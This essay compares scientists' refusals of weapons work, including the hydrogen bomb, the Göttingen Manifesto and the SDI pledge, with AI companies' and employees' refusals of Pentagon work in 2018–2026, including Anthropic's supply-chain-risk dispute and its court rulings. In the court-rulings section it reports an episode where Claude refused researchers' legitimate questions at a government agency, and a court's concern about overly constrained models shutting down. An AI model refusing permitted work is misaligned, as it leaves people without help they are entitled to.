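Hans Bethe was another physicist who would have been hard to replace. He had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and was an authority on how fusion powers the stars. After the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller asked him to help build a hydrogen bomb, and he declined. President Truman ordered a crash programme in January 1950, despite his scientific advisers' objections. Bethe then spoke out against the programme, arguing that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy the liberties and human values it was supposed to save (Garwin and Gottfried, *Hans in War and Peace*, 2005).

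That summer, after the Korean War had begun, Bethe joined the project. He explains in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that he hoped to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which he thought would make the United States safer than having one. In spring 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way to make it work. Bethe now thought that the United States should have the weapon first. He headed a theoretical group and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953.

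Bethe's objections had been moral, but in practice his refusal depended on whether the bomb could be built. Once he believed that it could, and that the Soviet Union would probably discover the method too, he no longer saw any point in staying out. Such a refusal is easy to defend because it responds to the facts, but it ends just when the project most needs people. Bethe was never comfortable with his decision. In 1954 he still called the hydrogen bomb a calamity, and he later said he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

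In 1954, Oppenheimer's accusers said he had discouraged people from working on the hydrogen bomb, so whether scientists' reluctance had delayed it became a serious question. Bethe testified that it had not. He said there was no sound design to work on until early 1951, and that adding people would not have produced one sooner. He was defending a friend, so his evidence isn't neutral. Garwin and Gottfried, who were also Bethe's friends, support his account. They report that Ulam and Fermi showed in 1950 that Teller's original design was unworkable.

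The hydrogen bomb project lacked a key idea until Teller and Ulam, who hadn't refused to work on it, supplied one. Nobody could have known beforehand that they would be the ones, so to prevent the discovery, a boycott would have had to include everyone who might have made it, in the Soviet Union as well as the United States. Soviet physicists tested a bomb of similar design in 1955.

### The Göttingen eighteen

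The West German physicists who signed the Göttingen Manifesto on 12 April 1957 refused as a group to work on nuclear weapons. The government wanted to arm its new army, the Bundeswehr, with tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces on a battlefield. Some of the physicists had already tried privately to dissuade the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss. According to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*, they decided those talks had failed when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer played down such weapons as especially harmless on 5 April. Adenauer had also compared them to improved artillery, which Lorenz, in a dissertation on the manifesto, treats as a rhetorical mistake that set off the protest.

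The Göttingen Manifesto's main author was Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, and its signers included Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born. Several of the signers had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. In the University of Göttingen's English text, *The Manifesto*, they pointed out that a tactical weapon could have about the same effect as the Hiroshima bomb, and that a hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr uninhabitable. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, but didn't believe it would do so reliably forever. They said that a small country like West Germany would be safer without nuclear weapons of any kind, and that none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons.

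They also said that peaceful nuclear energy was extremely important and that they wanted to go on working on it. They therefore gave up less by refusing, since they could keep their laboratories and much of their government support. Lorenz considers public relations for nuclear physics a possible motive. Peaceful and military work were also harder to separate than the manifesto suggested, because reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Kollert (2000), who studied the military motives in West German nuclear policy, calls the military use of supposedly peaceful technology "latent proliferation".

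The manifesto embarrassed the government in an election year. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) reported that Adenauer hurried to tell his party that the scientists were meddling in things they didn't understand. He said it was a pity they hadn't asked for his advice first. There were no demonstrations in Göttingen itself, but the following year a national campaign called "Fight the Nuclear Death" took up the cause.

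American activists gave the manifesto too much credit when they later said it had killed a West German bomb programme. Adenauer had promised in 1954 that West Germany would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the agreements that let it rearm and join NATO. In 1957 his government wanted aircraft and missiles able to deliver American warheads, which would remain in American custody. The physicists had refused to make nuclear weapons, which this plan didn't require.

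The protest also did not stop the plan. Adenauer's party won an outright majority in September 1957, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the Bundeswehr with the most modern weapons, including nuclear-capable ones. The signers had asked West Germany to go without "all kinds of nuclear weapons". It never had a bomb of its own, but its units later trained to deliver American warheads.

There is better evidence for other reasons why West Germany didn't build a nuclear weapon. Its security depended on the United States, its neighbours still feared German power, and the 1954 promise was a condition of its place in the alliance. The promise didn't cover work abroad, however, and Strauss tried to use that gap. Seven months after the manifesto, his ministry reached a secret understanding with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement when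 he returned to power in France in 1958. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

The secret talks show that the manifesto hadn't changed the government's intentions. It may have made a national bomb harder to attempt, because the country's most experienced nuclear physicists had publicly refused to work on one and any government that tried would have to overcome opposition the manifesto had helped to arouse. But no West German government ever tried, so we can safely say only that the manifesto reinforced a policy that alliances and treaties had largely fixed.

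### The pledge against Star Wars

The largest of these refusals concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which soon became known as Star Wars. This research programme followed President Reagan's call in March 1983 for a shield against nuclear missiles. In summer 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to sign a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as Physics Today reported at the time.

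By 13 May 1986, 6,500 people had signed, 3,700 of them faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They included majorities in 59 physics research departments. The organisers said 57 percent of the faculty in the top 20 departments had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The total later approached 7,000, according to John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. His main objection was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection.

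Despite these numbers, the programme had plenty of other people to choose from. In the first months of 1986 the SDI office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research from universities, and it could fund about one in ten. Even if nine-tenths of the applicants had joined the boycott, the remaining 300 could still have used up the money. The quality of the research might have suffered, since so many of the best physicists had signed. But the office's chief scientist, James Ionson, said the pledge would have no effect, because most signers worked in fields unrelated to SDI. Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the Cornell organisers, conceded that many people were still willing to do the research.

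Scientists were also less willing to sign when they had more to lose. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985, while engineers there were slower to join. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had some interest in SDI contracts. Scientists in industrial and government laboratories usually had little control over who funded their work, so pledging to refuse the money might have meant promising to resign. They circulated a letter to Congress instead.

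The organisers wanted to deprive the programme of political support as well as labour. Their pledge said that SDI's "political acceptance" depended on scientists taking part. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, argued that Congress would see every application for funding as a scientific endorsement of Reagan's plan. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reports that at Princeton, where three-quarters of the physics faculty signed, the signers wanted to show that the scientific community didn't support SDI. For this purpose it didn't matter whether they were replaceable, because another scientist's proposal to do the same research wouldn't cancel a signer's public judgement that the scheme was unworkable.

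Congress cut the administration's 1987 request for the programme from $5.35 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* puts the request at $4.8 billion, probably because it leaves out the Energy Department's share. The cut was 35 percent on the first figure and 27 percent on the second. James Abrahamson, the general in charge of SDI, had told a House committee that losing even $1 billion would have a major effect. In late 1986 he also complained that his opponents' signature drive was having an effect, although his office continued to deny that it was.

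The pledge does not fully explain the cut. Scribner says that members of Congress had noticed SDI's declining technical credibility and were angry about the administration's attempt to reinterpret the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Congress was also trying to reduce the deficit. Expert studies probably damaged the programme's credibility more than the signatures did, because they explained what was wrong with it. The signatures still helped critics by making it hard to dismiss the studies as the work of a few dissidents. Even after the cut, SDI had more money than in the previous year.

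A petition is also a poor measure of opinion, because people who disagree don't sign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. Evidently, many physicists who opposed SDI still supported the kind of research that signers were refusing to do.

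Some critics of SDI thought the boycott was a mistake. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restricting university research or putting pressure on colleagues. Some opponents at Cornell initially wanted to ban SDI research from campus but gave up the idea. A pledge restricts only those who sign it, though a young physicist may not feel entirely free if most of the department's senior faculty have signed. Pressure also came from the other side. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told senators that he didn't much want Pentagon money to go to people who spoke out against its aims.

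### The case for taking part

The best argument for working on the wartime bomb was Germany's secret uranium project. If the Allied physicists had refused and Germany had succeeded, Hitler would have had the only atomic bombs. The physicists couldn't know until late in the war how far behind the Germans were. Even Rotblat, who worked on the bomb and thought longer than most about its morality, wrote in 1985 that he wasn't an absolute pacifist and couldn't guarantee that he would act differently in the same situation.

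This is a strong argument for starting the project, but a weaker one for staying after late 1944. A scientist who accepted it ought to have asked, as Rotblat did, whether the danger still existed. By then other reasons for staying had replaced it, especially the war with Japan. Scientists could reasonably have found those reasons sufficient, but few had joined because of Japan, and no one had asked them to decide again whether to take part.

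A scientist inside a project may also have some influence over it. Bethe is the best example. President Eisenhower appointed him to his science advisory committee in 1957, where he pressed for a study of whether a test ban was feasible. He led that study and advised the American delegation at talks with the Soviet Union. The talks contributed to the 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. Bethe and Garwin, who had both worked on the hydrogen bomb, also had unusual authority when they criticised missile defence in 1968. A physicist who had refused all weapons work would probably not have had the same access to presidents or secret information.

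People with scruples may also be more useful inside a weapons program because, if they all leave, the work passes to colleagues who don't share their doubts and nobody is left to object.

At Los Alamos, however, most scientists with doubts stayed and put off objecting. Some told Rotblat that the debate should wait until after the test, which took place on 16 July 1945. That left three weeks for debate before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Insiders could also be prevented from speaking. After his decision on the hydrogen bomb, Truman ordered officials and government staff not to discuss it in public, and Bethe testified that Oppenheimer would no longer talk to him about policy even in private. Bethe could criticise the decision in 1950 because he wasn't a government employee and had stayed out of the project.

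Bethe's later influence doesn't settle whether he was right to join. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and Garwin and Gottfried say it did little to slow the arms race. In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Bethe called on scientists in every country to stop developing nuclear weapons, saying they could still influence events "by withholding their skills".

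## What has refusing military work achieved in AI?

Nuclear physicists could withhold only their own labour, because governments owned the plants and the bombs. In AI, private companies can also refuse military work, because they own the frontier models and armed forces usually have to buy access. Employees have tried since 2018 to stop their employers from selling AI to the military. In 2026 Anthropic rejected terms that the Pentagon wanted from every supplier.

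### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone video than they could watch. The project used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles and buildings, and Google was one of the contractors. When Google's staff found out, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Days later Google published AI Principles that ruled out weapons work.

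The protesters got most of what they asked for, probably because the contract was tiny by Google's standards, while machine-learning researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs.

Project Maven carried on without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that wanted military business, took on much of the work. In 2024 the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion in 2025. By then the software combined data from many sources and helped officers choose targets, which went far beyond labeling drone video. Google's withdrawal may have delayed some of this, but it didn't prevent it.

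The protest did change how the Pentagon saw Google. Eight years later, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped the Maven contract, according to a New York Times report from March 2026. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, quotes the report in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026).

### Anthropic's two exceptions

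American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

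In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to supply what national defence needs,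 to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. He argued that AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population, and that the law hadn't caught up.

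He did not object in principle to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. But he considered today's models too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. Like Bethe's refusal to work on the hydrogen bomb, his refusal depended on a technical judgement that could change. Anthropic wanted to keep the rest of its military business, much as the Göttingen physicists had wanted to keep working on nuclear energy.

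On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a memorandum that described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memorandum. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said they were "very close".

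### OpenAI and Google sign

OpenAI announced its own classified contract with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It claimed the contract protected the same two limits, but Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. After public criticism, OpenAI added language against deliberately spying on Americans.

Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing the two uses, and argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in first.

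Turner was trying to stop Google from signing a similar deal. He had begun in January by objecting to Google's sales of cloud services to immigration agencies, after federal officers killed two people. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he collected about 250 signatures from Google's AI staff on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March, at Turner's request, Dean joined other AI researchers in signing a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures made some officials more worried that the company might back out of military work again.

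Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would have allowed uses such as missile defence but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control. The proposal included a review body that could advise on contracts. If executives overruled that body, Google's AI staff would find out in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but according to Turner they never did.

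Outside the company, Turner asked Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, for a public statement. Russell agreed to try if he had time. Russell also chairs the steering committee of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. At a conference held by the association, its director promised to poll members on supporting Anthropic. Turner says neither the poll nor a statement ever appeared. This is Turner's account, and he admits that some of those who stayed silent may have had good reasons he didn't know about.

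In late April, over 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. News came out on 27 April that Google had signed one. Turner says the contract's wording on what the Pentagon "should not" do with Google's AI isn't binding, and he considers the terms weaker than OpenAI's. He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Google had accepted that it couldn't veto any use.

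Hassabis defended the deal by arguing that AI companies need to work with democratic governments so that democratic values prevail. Google managers also told staff that the Pentagon would only use the model through an interface and wouldn't receive the model itself. Turner replied that a company can help a democratic government without accepting all its terms. He also thought the interface would probably run on the military's own isolated servers, where Google couldn't monitor it.

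Protest worked in 2018 but not in 2026, partly because fewer people joined. The April letter had less than a sixth as many signatures as the Maven letter, even though Google had grown. Google also had more to lose by refusing, because it held many government contracts and had just seen what the administration did to Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the letter's organisers told reporters that "Maven is not over" and that they would keep organising until Google set enforceable limits.

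### The resignations

Turner resigned after Google signed, and published his account on 15 July. He said he could not stay in good conscience once the company had handed over its AI without enforceable restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He was not against all military work, as his proposal shows. He also thought taking part in the negotiation had proved worthless, because Google's senior people had been present throughout and hadn't obtained any binding limits.

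By July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, who said management had lost its moral compass.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October. Sam Biddle's interview with her, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), describes broader objections than Turner's. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and weapons manufacturers. The day after news of the Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society on the whole, and that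 racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions was a terrible idea. Better contract terms might have kept Turner at Google but probably wouldn't have satisfied Liguori.

Both could say publicly why they were leaving, which Rotblat could not do in 1944. Their explanations have reached a wide audience, but there is no sign yet that Google has changed the contract or that many colleagues have followed them.

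Dean left Google in August. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon. Nolan reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) that news of Dean's departure broke minutes after Google announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of DeepMind. Because so much else was going wrong at the laboratory, it would be rash to count Dean's exit as a refusal of military work.

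### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

The California case concerned Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers, because Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system.

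Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By August the government had backed away from that claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She also thought officials hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage, since Michael had kept negotiating and agencies had discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive cybersecurity work. Lin struck down the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

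The Washington case concerned Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

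In defining a supply chain risk, section 3252 refers to an adversary, while the 2018 act refers to any person. The majority of the court in Washington therefore thought that Anthropic could be a risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge read the 2018 act as requiring malicious intent too.

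The majority cited an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin discussed what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for government, and Anthropic helped solve the problem. The episode is therefore fairly weak evidence of how Claude would behave in a military operation. But the judges were deciding only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and they gave him wide latitude because it involved national security.

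The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that it was retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism. The majority in Washington concluded that the government made the designation because the company had refused a contract term, and that its advocacy played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. If the majority is right, a supplier can criticise the Pentagon freely, but the Pentagon can treat its refusal of a contract term as a security risk.

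For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and tell contractors not to use Claude in work on them, but Lin's injunction prevents it from banning contractors' other uses of Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

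### Who should decide what the military may do?

Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and betrayal. The argument behind the insults is serious. Voters elect the president and Congress, but not Amodei, and if the law permits a military operation, it seems wrong for a software supplier to forbid it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, agreed with Lin that courts should be able to review national security decisions. But he argued that a company that has become part of military systems can't reasonably keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Adenauer had made a similar complaint about the Göttingen physicists.

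Amodei accepted the main premise, replying that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wrote that the Pentagon could choose a contractor that suited it better, and that Anthropic would help with the change. On this view, the company was declining to sell something, as any business may, and the government remained free to buy it elsewhere or build it itself.

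Amodei's reply is strongest on the history of the contract. The two limits were there from the start, and the Pentagon had accepted them, granted Anthropic a security clearance and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The reply is less convincing about dependence. When Hegseth made his threats, Anthropic was the only AI contractor with models running on classified networks, according to Platformer, a technology newsletter, so the Pentagon couldn't easily switch to another supplier. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. Lin noted that this was an offer to relax a limit, but an officer in an emergency might reasonably see it as a veto.

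The Pentagon's argument also has a weakness, because a use can be lawful without voters having approved it. If Amodei is right that surveillance law predates what AI can do, Congress has never really decided whether the government may use AI in this way. An "any lawful use" clause leaves the executive to judge the limits of its own power, often in secret. Congress could settle the matter by legislating, and a supplier's refusal does nothing to prevent that. But a company's limits are a poor substitute for legislation, because Anthropic chose these two and its next chief executive could drop them or choose worse ones.

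None of this counts against someone who resigns. Turner and Liguori had no power over military operations, and even the Pentagon's strongest supporters don't argue that engineers must stay in their jobs.

### Replacing a supplier

Companies that refuse military work can be replaced, just as physicists could. The Pentagon needs only one good supplier for a given job, so refusal can withhold the technology only if every capable company refuses. Fortune reported that by May, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to terms like those Anthropic rejected. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon if Google had refused. He thinks an early refusal by Google might have led to a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is what the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted. Such a coalition would have been fragile, because any one member could have broken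 it and won the contracts by agreeing to supply the Pentagon.

Armed forces can also use open-weight models. If these stay close behind the best models, even a refusal by every leading company would delay the military only modestly.

But replacing a supplier takes time, and Anthropic was harder to replace than Hegseth suggested. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out, and Michael was still trying to reach an agreement after the designation. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos in April. A company with the best model for a particular job has some bargaining power until a rival catches up.

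Anthropic's refusal made the terms of military AI contracts a public issue. Without it, the Pentagon would probably have obtained its "any lawful use" clause from every major company with little public discussion, and OpenAI might not have felt the need to claim the same limits or revise its wording. The refusal also led to Lin's ruling that the government may not punish a supplier for criticism, although the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves companies with much less protection than they might have hoped. The refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI for any lawful use, and nobody outside the government can tell whether it prevented any surveillance or attack.

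Other companies have also seen what refusal can cost. Amodei said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation didn't affect the vast majority of Anthropic's customers, but by September the company was claiming billions of dollars in lost business. In October, seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon can penalise any safeguard it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, so they had reason to stress the danger. Still, a supplier that reads the September decision is more likely to drop a restriction than to fight over it.

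### Replacing researchers

Turner considered how easily Google could replace its staff before he chose his tactics. He judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 research engineers quit, because a few people who are hard to replace drive most AI teams. It might care if ten of those people quit, or even one, if that one was Dean, who helped to lead the Gemini project. Turner avoided building a larger coalition of senior staff. He reasoned that Google could offer some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and that once a few had accepted, the others would conclude that leaving was pointless.

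Turner's plan relied on Dean threatening to leave. Turner believes Dean never did, because he thinks the contract would otherwise have contained some binding limits. But Pichai might have heard such a threat and decided that losing Dean was better than being treated like Anthropic. So we can't tell from this episode whether a star researcher could have stopped the deal. By the time Dean left, Google had signed, and his colleagues were already benefiting from his work on Gemini.

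A union could address the problem of bonuses, because its members decide together and executives can't buy them off one at a time. Some DeepMind staff in London began trying to unionise in 2025, partly because of military contracts. But a union has to recruit a large share of the workforce before it can threaten a serious stoppage, and many AI researchers are highly paid and own shares in their employers. British law protects strikes over pay and working conditions, but it might not protect a strike over the company's choice of customers. A right to decline particular projects on grounds of conscience would be easier to present as a working condition. It would spare individuals from work they object to, but the company could still give that work to someone else.

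AI may be making researchers easier to replace. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If models take over part of the work, a project needs fewer people and can continue despite more refusals. In the earlier example, a job needed 60 of the 100 people who could do it, so 41 refusals would stop it. If automation did a quarter of the work, the job would need only 45 people, and it would take 56 refusals to stop it.

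Anthropic's figure doesn't show that a quarter of its researchers are now dispensable. The company used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and people were still supervising Claude. It also has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable, and its figures don't cover other laboratories. A company may also use automation to do more research with the same staff, in which case a walkout would still do it serious harm.

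Automation could even strengthen the position of a few people. If Claude does more of the routine programming and experiments, progress depends more on whoever chooses the research questions and checks the results. Those people could slow a project considerably by leaving together. But they would be the best paid and most senior, and at Google in April, nearly all the senior staff who shared Turner's concerns stayed.

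## Do warnings from inside a programme change its course?

Many physicists who had doubts about nuclear weapons stayed in the programme and tried to warn the people in charge. Between 1944 and 1949, Niels Bohr, a committee under James Franck, Leo Szilard and the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers each urged restraint, without success. AI researchers and executives have also issued warnings, and they are much freer to speak in public than the physicists were, though doing so can cost them money.

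### Bohr's appeal for talks with Stalin

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned in England how far the bomb project had got. Robert Oppenheimer described what Bohr did next in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in shortened form. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break up after the war and a nuclear arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone speaking for him, to discuss joint control of atomic energy with Stalin while the two countries were still allies and nobody had a bomb. He thought control would need an "open world", in which no country could hide anything that threatened the others. In March 1945 he wrote that if the Western powers waited until they were far ahead, their offer might look like coercion.

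Roosevelt and Churchill both met Bohr in 1944. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early that year, and Roosevelt sent an encouraging reply. Bohr met Churchill that spring but could hardly speak, because Churchill spent the meeting bickering with his own scientific adviser. A long talk with Roosevelt in August went much better.

In September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and initialled a secret note on "tube alloys", the British code name for the project (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). They rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Bohr had actually proposed private talks with one government, and a public explanation only if they succeeded.

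Bohr reached Roosevelt through Frankfurter, who had no official part in the project, and this probably added to the distrust. *Bush's Memo of Conference* records Roosevelt's account of a visit from Frankfurter, who was worried about the project's future and had discussed it with Bohr. Churchill was especially angry at the idea that Western and Soviet scientists might prepare the ground for talks, and said Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", as von Hippel reports. Bohr never got through to Roosevelt again. He also wanted to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but never could.

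Officials with better access had similar ideas. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed an international organisation with access to every atomic laboratory and plant in the world. But neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office.

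Bohr correctly predicted the arms race, but talks might not have prevented it. Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 and already knew about the American one from his spies. Telling him about it would therefore have revealed little, but he had good reason to continue until he had his own bomb. Bohr's open world would also have required him to admit foreign inspectors to one of the most secretive countries on earth. An early approach might at least have shown whether he would consider this.

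### The Franck Report

Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, briefed his staff on the government's plans on 2 June 1945. Compton's briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Franck, a German refugee who had once worked on poison gas, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. They finished their report on 11 June.

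Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that the American nuclear monopoly couldn't last. Foreign physicists knew the basic facts, and a country as large as the Soviet Union was almost certain to have uranium. Other nations might overcome the American lead in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.) Having more bombs wouldn't make the United States safe, because a rival afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They saw international control as the only protection, unless Americans were willing to disperse their cities. Such control would require trust, which a surprise attack on Japan might destroy.

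The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could still use it against Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved. If there was little chance of an agreement, the committee thought the United States should put off even a demonstration, to delay the arms race and lengthen its lead.

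Both arguments counted against a surprise attack, but they led to different policies. The government should show the bomb to the world if an agreement was possible and hide it if not. Choosing between these policies required a judgement about Stalin that physicists had no special expertise to make.

The report went to Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy. The committee consulted its scientific panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June the panel replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But it recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. It added that scientists had no special competence in solving political and military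 problems.

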